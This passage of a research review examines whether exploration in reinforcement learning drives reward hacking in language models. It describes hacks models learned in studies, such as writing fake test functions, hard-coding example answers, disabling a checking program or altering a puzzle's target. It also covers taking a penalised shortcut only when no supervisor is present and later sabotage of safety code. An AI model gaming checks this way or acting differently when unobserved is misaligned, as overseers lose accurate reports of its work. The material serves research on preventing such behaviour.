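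Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six algorithms, using the same 8,000 problems and 8 rollouts per problem for each. They sorted valid solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the strategies' shares. This number is 2 for two strategies with equal shares and 1.38 for a 90/10 split. The table gives some results for the smaller model. "Average accuracy" covers five mathematics tests with one answer per problem, and "strategies kept" compares the effective number with its value before training.

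| Training method | Average accuracy | MATH-500, 64 attempts | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.05% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 24.43% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.75% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| KL-Cov | 23.35% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 24.03% | 85.6% | 83.7% |

Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy and finished with one of the lowest entropies. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training, yet hardly improved on the untrained model. GTPO's entropy was close to zero after a quarter of the training, and its average accuracy still rose slightly. Higher entropy was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a better score on one attempt. But GTPO lost about 7 points on MATH-500 with 64 attempts, so a very narrow policy did hurt performance there.

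The ranking changed with the larger model, where KL-Cov had the highest average, 35.72%, compared with 31.69% for GRPO. The Clip-Cov run broke down late in training, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.2%. Each combination was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. On an AIME test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that score and 0.67 to the five-test average. The link between strategies kept and success over many attempts is also tentative, since it rests on six runs at one model size and five at the other.

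### Temperature, bonuses and the point of no return

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model without known correct answers. It samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. The policy then tends to collapse onto the answer it already preferred, whether or not that answer is right. Hwang and Hwang (2026) analysed a simplified model of this process, with one question at a time, in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*

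In their model, a higher sampling temperature changes how quickly the policy collapses but not whether it does. The leading answer remains the leading answer at any temperature, so it still collects the most reward for agreement. A term that spreads the policy's probability over all the answers can change the outcome, depending on its coefficient c. They worked this out exactly for a term that pulls the policy towards equal probabilities, with a reward equal to the chance that another sample agrees. For n possible answers, the boundaries are

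1/n and n ÷ 4(n − 1).

With ten answers, the two boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Below the lower boundary, every stable policy concentrates on one answer. Above the upper one, the policy ends up spread equally over all ten, which prevents collapse but is useless for choosing an answer. Between them, the outcome depends on the starting policy. If the leading answer has 20% of the probability and the others share the rest equally, a coefficient above 0.18 prevents collapse. If the leader has 40%, the coefficient must exceed 0.27. Exploration added early can therefore prevent collapse with a smaller coefficient than exploration added late. An entropy bonus has a similar intermediate range, although part of that result rests on numerical calculation rather than proof.

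The same coefficient can also have different effects depending on where the algorithm adds the bonus. Hwang and Hwang studied a bonus of −log(share) for each answer, where the share is its fraction of the group. In a group of 8 with 7 identical answers, the majority reward favours the common answer by 1 point, and the bonus favours the rare one by log 8 − log(8/7) = log 7 ≈ 1.95. A coefficient above 1/1.95 ≈ 0.51 therefore gives the rare answer the higher score. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, here 0.33. If the program adds the bonus after that division, the common answer's lead is about 3 instead of 1, and the coefficient must exceed 1.55.

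The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 128 problems, chosen so that the model's majority answer was wrong for half of them. Without the bonus, 66–79% of the eligible problems had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. Applying the bonus before the division, with a coefficient of 0.6, reduced this to at most 1.9%, but applying it after the division with the same coefficient left it at 62–77%.

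Preventing collapse with the bonus raised the share of problems the model solved within 32 attempts from 56.1% to 71.0%, but lowered the share it solved on a single attempt from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a separate model chose the best of 32 answers, the bonus raised accuracy from 52.6% to 56.9%. The original model, with neither bonus nor training, still did better, at 60.3%. A bonus that treats all answers alike can keep a right answer available, but it cannot favour that answer over a wrong majority. RLVR has a checker that can favour the right answer, so these figures don't carry over to it directly.

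### Exploring at the points of decision

If most tokens in a solution are routine wording, an entropy bonus on all of them wastes much of its effect. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, describe a method that concentrates the bonus where the model is undecided. It works in three steps:

1. At each position, consider only the most probable tokens, and calculate how evenly the model spreads its probability over them and how close the top two are. An even split between two tokens gets a closeness score of 1, and a 90/10 split gets 0.2.
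2. Give positions with high combined scores more weight in the entropy bonus.
3. Add a penalty if entropy at those positions falls below a set fraction of its level early in training.

A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 41.6% on five mathematics tests when its final answer was the majority choice among 8 to 32 attempts. That was 6.1 points above GRPO and 2.9 above the best competing method, which adjusts the strength of the bonus but not its position. Individual attempts averaged 32.7% accuracy, compared with 30.3% for GRPO and 32.4% for that competitor. Most of the benefit therefore appears when the answer is chosen by a vote among several attempts. The majority-vote score fell to 38.3% without the weighting by position and to 38.8% without the penalty, which suggests that both parts matter. The method may misidentify which tokens are decisive, because a model can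 also be uncertain between two words that mean the same thing.

### When exploration pays

Exploration helps most clearly when an agent would otherwise never reach a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, novelty bonuses and a memory of promising places helped because they led the agent through a long sequence of actions that extra randomness at each step would rarely have completed. A language model that already solves a problem occasionally gains less from exploration than from training that preserves its rarer correct answers, either by using larger groups of rollouts or by limiting the updates that narrow the policy fastest.

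The value of more exploration depends on how people will use the model. Someone who takes the first answer may be better served by a narrow policy, while someone who can check 64 answers, or pick the most common one, has more reason to want variety. We can't tell from entropy which of these users will benefit, because entropy doesn't distinguish between several valid proofs and several kinds of mistake. The bonus coefficient alone isn't enough either, since 0.6 prevented collapse at one point in the algorithm and failed at another.

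## Experiments on whether more exploration gives more reward hacking

An agent that makes more attempts should come across more loopholes. To test this, researchers would need to train the same model on the same flawed task with different amounts of exploration and count the hacks, but few have done so. Other experiments changed a model's starting habits or its instructions, and these changes often mattered more than the amount of exploration.

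### Hacking on programming problems

Deng and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They trained two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Their 325 runs followed 33 training recipes and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the problems, the learning rate (how much each update changes the model) and the number of rollouts per problem.

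In 305 of the runs, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its program, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own version, and the grader would run it. The reward was 0.5 points if the program compiled, plus 3 points if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. A wrong program with a fake test could therefore earn the same 3.5 points as a correct one. In the other 20 runs, the loophole was that the grader accepted any program that passed the few examples printed in the problem, so a model could memorise their answers.

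Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. If a run never reaches that point, they record its last step. In the 305 runs, they count even a correct program as a hack if the model's own test function is weaker than the real tests. A model that solved the problem and added a short, honest test could count as hacking. An onset at step 100 therefore doesn't mean that half the programs were wrong by then.

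Deng and colleagues used 16 rollouts for each of 16 problems by default, or 256 per step. With 32 or 64 rollouts per problem, hacking could take over at an earlier step. Their explanation, which matches the discovery arithmetic, is that more attempts make a rare hack more likely to appear and be reinforced.

But a run with 64 rollouts per problem generates 1,024 rollouts per step, four times as many as a run with 16. If it reached onset in half as many steps, it would still have used twice as many rollouts. To use fewer, it would have to reach onset in less than a quarter of the steps. The result is therefore a useful warning for someone who plans a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't show that larger groups cause more hacking for the same amount of sampling.

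Chance also has a large effect on onset. When Deng and colleagues split each recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average across eight recipes, and by 40% for the recipe with 32 rollouts. A comparison based on one run at each setting would therefore be very unreliable.

Some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach onset than models that rarely hacked. For the same starting model, onset also depended on the learning rate and the order of the problems. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when there are few correct programs to compete with the hacks.

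### Predicting when hacking will take over

Because a full training run is expensive, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, also called SimHack, that predicts onset in advance. It doesn't model the network's parameters. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else:

1. Sample the starting model many times on each problem to estimate the three probabilities.
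2. Take the next problems in the planned order, and draw the planned number of imaginary rollouts from their probabilities.
3. Give each rollout credit according to how its reward compares with the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the credited rollouts to update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch.
5. Repeat until the end of the planned run, then simulate the whole run again, 100 times in all, to get a range of onset times.

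In simplified form, the update in step 4 is

new S ∝ α × S + β,

where S holds the probabilities for one problem. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, including tendencies that spread from other problems. The simulator learns how rollouts affect α and β from a few real runs.

In practice, training updates scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, so equal increases in a score can raise the probability by different amounts. Suppose a model hacks a problem 1% of the time. Adding 3 to the score for hacking raises its probability to 17%, and adding another 3 raises it to 80%. Hacking can therefore seem to take over suddenly even if training raises its score at a steady rate.

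Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted onset for the larger one under eight other recipes. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, or 12.9% without one low-learning-rate recipe. The error for that recipe was exactly zero, probably because most real and simulated runs never reached onset and so were assigned the same final step. Using five real runs to predict the median of five more gave an average error of 23.5%. The ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator starts to save time after about three candidate recipes.

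The simulator's errors were 19.3% for 32 rollouts per problem and 8.5% for 64, although all ten reference runs used 16. The simulator only samples behaviours and reinforces them, so these results are some evidence that the same process drives reward hacking in the real runs.

They then used the simulator to choose four problem orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four comparison orders. The comparison orders included a random order, one with easy problems first and one with hacking-prone problems first, so the delay relative to the random order alone may have been different. Before hacking began, the chosen orders also produced honest correct programs 4.7% more often, in relative terms. Changing the problem order can therefore delay hacking considerably without changing the number of rollouts.

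Sometimes a less common kind of failure was the one that spread. With the loophole that accepted memorised examples, ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One hard-coded program, meant to count the ways to colour a grid, listed the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size.

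### Exploration starts from learned habits

A language model explores by sampling from habits it already has. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed those habits directly. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. The first contains some numbers, a target and a blank for an expression that combines the numbers to reach the target. The second contains the program that checks the answer. The model can rewrite both.

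The proxy reward is 1 if the checking program approves the answer. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A separate program that the model can't tamper with checks this. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3 and 4 and the target is 20. A correct answer is (2 + 3) × 4. A model can cheat by changing the target to 9 and writing 2 + 3 + 4, or by making the checking program approve everything. The researchers used the true reward only to measure hacking, not to train the model.

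Of the eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the puzzle itself, even though they had the same loophole and would have been rewarded for using it.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that hadn't hacked to imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the checking program, including roughly 190 hacks, about 1.2% of the total. After this training, the models still almost never hacked. But during the reinforcement learning that followed, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, and they exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

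When they removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. The reinforcement learning hadn't changed, so the difference came from the examples the model had learned to imitate.

The share of hacks in the training data also mattered. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking consistently rose most slowly at 5%. For Llama-3.2-3B, it reached about 80% at every share, though it had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set. The larger set contained about 190 hacks and the 5% set only 100, which suggests that the proportion of hacks matters more than their number.

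Imitation may also have influenced which hack the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always disabled the checking program. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which discovered hacking during reinforcement learning, always changed the target. The models differ, so imitation may not be the only reason. At a temperature of 0, where a model always writes its most probable token, the 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% at a temperature of 1. By then it hacked by default, and random variation occasionally led it to do something else.

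Once a hack is common, training spreads it with very little exploration. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs that began with a model already trained on hacks. At the start, 56.2% of the answers that passed the verifier were hacks. After 320 sampled responses, this had risen to 97.8%, and the share of all answers that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Learned hacks can also spread to other tasks and other kinds of misbehaviour. After training on the arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% of the programs that passed the visible tests on a standard coding benchmark, up from 4% before any of this training. It used a different trick on the benchmark, copying expected answers from the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and co-workers, in which Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate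 with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 experiment at Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, as evidence that hacking in training can lead to harmful actions after deployment. These results make hacks more serious, but they cover only what happens after a model has learned to hack, so they don't show whether exploration caused the hacking.

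### Loopholes in real regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested temperature, another measure of exploration. They collected 32 real sets of rules in which people had once found loopholes, including rules on airline tickets, drug patents and bankruptcy, and removed the amendments that had closed them. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters then learned to score well under the old rules:

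1. The model reads the rules, its role and the scoring system, and writes a group of strategies in plain language.
2. A second language model works out which actions each strategy involves, what would follow from them and how many points they would earn.
3. Training reinforces the strategies that score best within the group.
4. The system turns each successful loophole into a new rule that forbids it, and adds that rule to the next prompt.

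Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes. In the airline task, it earned one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for reaching the destination. It suggested booking a flight with a stopover in the city the traveller wants to visit, skipping the last leg, and taking only hand luggage, because a checked bag would continue to the flight's final stop. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments that later closed loopholes in the rules.

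Across the 32 sets of rules, training rediscovered 61.25% of the known loopholes. Sampling the same number of strategies from the model before this training found 53.75%, so the model could already find most of them given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning added only 7.5 percentage points. The real loopholes were already public, so the model may have read about some of them. In 20 fictional settings, sampling found 60.6% of the loopholes and training found 52.1%.

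Liu and colleagues also trained the model at different temperatures on three of the real rule sets. The table shows the share of known loopholes the model found.

| Temperature | Insider share trading | International tax | Bankruptcy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 1.0 | 40% | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 90% | 80% |

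The average rises with temperature, as expected if wider exploration finds more loopholes. However, the results for insider trading go up and down, and the table covers only three sets of rules. If each set has ten known loopholes, as the airline rules do, the difference between 70% and 80% is three loopholes out of 30. Even runs at the lowest temperature found more than half of the known loopholes.

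Other exploration settings made little difference. The average stayed between 67% and 73% with KL penalties from 0.001 to 0.5, and between 63% and 73% with three entropy coefficients, with no steady trend in either case. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, reports more hacking under GRPO when the KL penalty was small. The models there began to give very short answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned reward. A KL penalty may work better against such answers because it penalizes sudden changes in style. A sensible-sounding plan to save money on flights may already be close to what the starting model would write, so the penalty would discourage it less.

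### When the exploration bonus is the loophole

An agent can also hack the reward for exploring. Suppose the agent earns a bonus equal to its error in predicting what it will see next. It soon learns to predict ordinary rooms and stops earning the bonus there, but a television showing random static remains unpredictable. If each dot is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, and the average squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. The agent can keep collecting the bonus by standing in front of the screen.

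Researchers call this the noisy-television problem. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel to a random picture. Agents with a prediction-error bonus learned to reach the goal much more slowly than they did without the television, though some eventually reached it. The agent that stopped to watch moving water in Pokémon Red had a similar problem with a different kind of bonus.

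In language models, a bonus for improbable answers can reward incoherent text. *CDE* (2025) caps this kind of bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward, so a wrong answer that scores 0 gets no bonus, however improbable it is.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) identifies the same weakness in a bonus for varied answers. On a hard problem, a model can write eight different answers much more easily than one correct answer, so the bonus may become its main source of reward. The method therefore limits the bonus and gradually reduces its weight during training. In these cases, a stronger exploration bonus creates a new proxy to hack, even if the original reward has no loopholes.

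### Agents that get stuck on a hack

The best-known opposing result comes from work on search engines. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite queries so that a search system would find better documents. The reward, from 0 to 1, measured how well the first ten results were ranked. The original queries already scored 0.663 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. Many rewrites scored lower, so the model learned to copy the query unchanged.

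The original instruction was to keep the query unless a better one was available. To discourage the model from copying the query, Wang and colleagues replaced this with an instruction that encouraged new rewrites. They also tried deducting 0.02 points for an exact copy.

| Training condition | Queries changed | Search score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the query if no better one is found | 50.9% | 0.671 |
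| Instruction to explore | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Instruction to explore, plus the penalty | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The new instruction accounts for all of the gain. The penalty made copying even rarer but slightly lowered the score, probably because some queries were already as good as the model could make them. Wang and colleagues call both measures forced exploration, but neither adds rollouts or randomness. The instruction changes the model's starting behavior, and the penalty works only because the designers already knew about the hack.

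Whether copying was a hack is also debatable, because the search results were real and the earlier instruction had told the model to leave some queries unchanged. Copying is closer to the delivery robot's habit of taking the main road than to its false arrivals behind the clinic. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can settle for an easy reward and do better once something makes it try alternatives.

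In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had less success with the same idea. They converted small grid games designed to test AI safety into text and trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play them. In a game called Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that deducts points, but the agent sees this penalty only when a supervisor is present. The true reward always includes it. The models learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Telling them to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move made them explore more at first, but they settled on the shortcut once they had found it.

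Adding an entropy bonus didn't help either. With a coefficient of 0.01, the models learned the same hacks as before, and with 0.1, they produced incoherent text. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the agents needed to stick with a different route for many moves, but the bonus mainly varied individual tokens.

They attribute these hacks to too little exploration, because the models found an easy reward before they found the safe policy. That explanation doesn't fit Absent Supervisor well. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more than the safe route, so an agent that had tried every route would still take it.

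The results from their boat-racing game are less clear-cut. The trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 points of proxy reward this way and almost no true reward. A much larger Qwen model, which had no training on the game, completed laps and earned 24 points of proxy reward and 48 of true reward. Completing laps would have raised the smaller models' proxy reward by only about 2 points, so exploration alone would have given them little to learn from.

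In a third game, the agent loses a point for every step and must find a goal on an island without entering the water. Many of the models learned to walk straight into the water, because failing quickly lost fewer points than a long, unsuccessful search. In one of its three runs, the largest model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum. The proxy and true rewards are identical in this game, so walking into the water was a bad solution rather than reward hacking. But the game still shows that an agent needs to be able to find a much higher-scoring alternative to escape a bad habit.

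### When exploration finds hacks and when it escapes them

These results fit the theoretical expectation that exploration helps an agent stop hacking only if an honest solution earns more reward than the hack. A good rewrite of a query scored higher than a copy, so pushing the agent to try alternatives helped. The unsupervised shortcut scored higher than the safe route, so more exploration only delayed the hack. In SimHack's programming tasks, a fake test and a correct program earned the same reward, so the outcome depended on which one the model produced more reliably, which on hard problems was often the fake test.

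Because starting habits matter so much, only reducing the number of rollouts or the temperature may delay a hack without preventing it.

Limited evidence suggests that more exploration by itself produces more hacking. The main findings are that hacking began after fewer training steps when there were more rollouts per problem, and that loopholes increased with temperature on three sets of rules. A better test would keep the total number of rollouts fixed, vary the number per problem, and repeat the comparison with hacks that earn more reward than honest solutions, the same reward, and less.

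## Studies of whether people can understand what an agent has found

No published study seems to have trained agents with different amounts of exploration and then tested how well people could explain or predict the resulting policies. The idea that wide exploration makes solutions harder to understand therefore rests on indirect evidence. A direct test in a small game would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train some agents with a small entropy bonus and others with a large one, pair agents with equal scores, and ask people to predict each agent's next move.

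### Agents are harder to predict while they explore

Random actions make an agent harder to predict almost by definition. If the delivery robot takes the main road at a junction on 95% of trips, an observer who always guesses the main road is right 95% of the time. If it picks between two roads at random with equal probability, no guessing strategy can be expected to be right more than 50% of the time. Over ten such junctions, the chance of guessing the whole route is about 60% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

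In *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018), simulated agents crossed a grid while revealing as little as possible about their paths. The more a task restricted the paths, the lower their entropy was, and the fewer observations it took on average to predict them. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) instead trains agents to keep the entropy of their paths low so that others can anticipate them.

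The problem also affects agents that learn from a human trainer who watches them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), the theory behind the learning method calls for the agent to sample its actions at random. The agent instead always takes its most probable action, because a trainer would find a random mixture of actions hard to interpret. This reason for the design did not come from a test with trainers.

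*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) measures how predictable players' choices are, using a sequence-prediction model in place of a human observer. Players made one free choice in short games and six in long ones. Exploring is worth more in the long games because players can use what they learn in later choices. Choices were least predictable early in the long games and generally became more predictable towards the end. But even the last of the six was less predictable than the single choice in the short games. Exploring had no further use by that point, so its value for future choices can't explain the remaining difference.

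This kind of unpredictability mostly disappears when exploration stops. If a trained robot always takes the route it rates highest, anyone who has seen it pass the junction can easily predict its choice, however randomly it behaved while learning. Its designers may still not know why it rates that route highest.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, so it offers a good test of whether people can learn what a machine discovered on its own. Lisa Schut and co-workers, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), extracted some of its ideas and taught them to grandmasters. In outline, they found the ideas like this:

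1. Collect positions in which AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to another, and record the network's internal activity along both lines.
2. Look for a pattern in that activity that is stronger along the preferred line. Each such pattern is a candidate concept.
3. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept, and keep the concept only if this version then chooses better moves in other positions that involve it.
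4. Discard concepts that records of human play already capture well.

Four grandmasters first chose moves unaided in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that involved the same concepts. All four did better in the final round than in the first.

So discoveries made by a search without human examples aren't necessarily too hard to learn, at least for some of the best players in the world. The study is weaker evidence of how well the teaching works, because all four players received the lessons and practice with this kind of exercise may explain part of the improvement. The filter in step 3 also removed concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, so nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could master. Finally, the grandmasters learned from examples rather than from a statement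 of each concept, so a player who has learned to predict AlphaZero's moves may be no better at explaining them.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and co-workers examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. After superhuman programs arrived, the players' decisions improved significantly. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

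Players could benefit without understanding the programs by memorising some of the new moves, and other changes in professional training may also have helped. Still, Move 37 seems to have baffled people only temporarily, since a move that breaks convention stops being puzzling once the convention changes. Neither study compared programs that had explored more with programs that had explored less.

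### Rewriting a policy in a simpler form

When people can't read a network directly, they can train a simpler policy to imitate it. This is policy distillation. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, describe a procedure that works as follows:

1. Let the trained network, the expert, play the game, and record each situation it meets and the action it takes.
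2. Fit a simple student policy, such as a short decision tree, to these records.
3. Let the student play, and record what the expert would have done in each situation the student reaches.
4. Add the new records to the old ones and fit a new student.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a set number of times, and keep the last student.

Step 3 is there because one mistake may put a student in a situation the expert never faced. Students that learned only from the expert's own games did worse.

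One variant gives each situation a weight,

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V is the return the expert expects and the minimum is over the available actions. If the robot's options at a junction are worth 6, 4 and −20, and the expert takes the best one, the weight is 26. At a junction with options worth 6 and 5, it is 1. A mistake beside the steps therefore counts 26 times as much as a mistake between two similar roads.

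Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 students, which are policies that imitate an expert, across 16 tasks. The students included decision trees, linear formulas and very small networks. On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, they almost always matched their experts. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average even with the best imitation method. Some fairly simple students succeeded at Pong, whose state has 20 dimensions, but none reached the target score in Seaquest, whose state has 180.

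They also estimated which features of a task best predicted how simple its successful students were. The number of state dimensions accounted for 81% of the prediction when they measured simplicity by the time needed to compute an action, and 36% when they measured it by program size. This suggests that the task itself is a source of difficulty, but they did not analyze how the experts had explored. The experts for the simulated robots came from SAC, an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus, and were harder to copy than those for the simple control tasks. This is weak evidence that exploration made them harder to copy, because the robot tasks were also harder, and the Atari experts, which had no entropy bonus, were hard to copy too.

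Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, measured how much performance is lost when a readable copy replaces the original agent. They trained agents on two Atari games and on LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently, and recorded 1,000 episodes from each. They then fitted three kinds of copy: decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single sum and rounds it to the number of an action. The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

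| Game and training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
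| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels, so action 7 need not have an effect between those of actions 6 and 8. The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each took the same action throughout, so any copy matched it perfectly and there was no strategy to explain.

A copy can earn a high return without being a good explanation of the network. For the DQN agent on LunarLander, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of situations and logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet logistic regression earned almost twice the network's return, and the tree less than half. A copy that plays so much better than the original must be doing something different, so its formulas can't fully explain the original's play. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary, which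 makes sense if the goal is to use the copy, but agreement should come first if the goal is to understand the network.

People can also follow a decision tree's steps without knowing what its inputs represent. In the Atari games, a network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which the tree uses as features. To reach one decision in Ms. Pac-Man, the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then feature 7 at most 1.97, then feature 11 at most 20.08, but feature 13 has no known meaning. The same kind of tree is much more informative in LunarLander, where the features are quantities such as speed and angle.

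Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, distilled an agent that trades a financial asset using prices, trading volumes and the time of day. The resulting copy reduced to a simple rule: buy when traders at the best current prices want to buy more than others are offering to sell, and sell when they want to buy less. The researchers conclude that the agent had learned this rule, which makes money if trading is free. But they also measured which features the original agent relied on and found that most were important, whereas the rule uses only two. The copy may have kept most of the behaviour that earned money but left out much of what the agent did. Comparing the agent with the rule when the other features favoured the opposite trade would help to settle this.

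### Few explanations face a test on people

Distillation is one branch of explainable reinforcement learning. The field has no agreed classification, as Saulières (2026) notes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. That survey reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods by whether they explain through features, states, training data or models.

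Explanation methods can produce a readable policy, pick out critical moments in an agent's play, or estimate how much each part of the input affected an action. Counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently, are less common. They would be the natural way to find out whether the robot takes the canal path because of traffic or because of wet pavement. Some of the more popular methods can also be manipulated. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that methods that alter the input and observe the output can give misleading explanations.

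Researchers seldom ask whether any of this helps people. A 2021 review by Wells and Bednarz named the lack of user studies as a limitation of the field. Kohler and colleagues avoided user studies because of their cost and measured computing time and program size instead. The two measures give different results. Trees do better than networks on time because the program follows only one branch, but a small network can be shorter than a large tree. Kohler and colleagues also object to the maze theorem's assumption that a policy is interpretable simply because it is a tree.

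When researchers do involve people, the tests are often undemanding. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four kinds of policy was the most interpretable. The instructions included the words "You do not have to carefully read them". Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree and asked them to work out its action in four Ms. Pac-Man situations. A perfect score would show that they could follow the tree, but not that they understood the network behind it or could predict the network's moves without the tree.

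Plain language doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Why?* (2021) compares a visual interface with written explanations of an agent's behaviour. Several participants gave up on the written explanations because they were long and hard to follow. On one task, those who finished took an average of 97.8 seconds with the text and 39.7 seconds with the visual interface. On another, the averages were almost equal, at 55.8 and 56.2 seconds, but this comparison makes the text look better than it was because it leaves out the people who gave up.

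### Tracking the shift from exploring to exploiting

Most of these methods examine a finished policy, but Goel and colleagues follow an agent while it learns to attack simulated computer networks in Microsoft's CyberBattleSim. They record how much reward it earns, how many machines it controls, how highly it values each action, and how large its prediction errors are. They use these records to describe when it stops exploring widely and settles on a tactic. On a network of 22 machines, the agent came to prefer cracking a store of passwords, while on a network of 500 it preferred checking whether other machines ran Windows.

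Goel and colleagues interpret the second preference as a strategy of mapping a large network before attacking it. This is plausible, but they also warn that agents sometimes inflate their reward by repeating nearly useless actions, and a high value estimate could reflect either behavior. They separate an early phase from a late one by whether the agent controls half the machines, and report average rewards of 385 and 611 on the largest network. Part of that gap follows from how they define the phases, since agents earn reward by taking control of machines.

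Goel and colleagues also compared two exploration schedules. One started with 90% random actions and multiplied that rate by 0.95 until it reached 1%. The other started at 0.1% and added 0.5 percentage points per step until it reached 90%. Agents on the falling schedule earned more reward and discovered more machines, which they credit to broader exploration. This comparison is closer to the missing experiment than the other studies are, but they did not measure whether anyone could explain the resulting agents.

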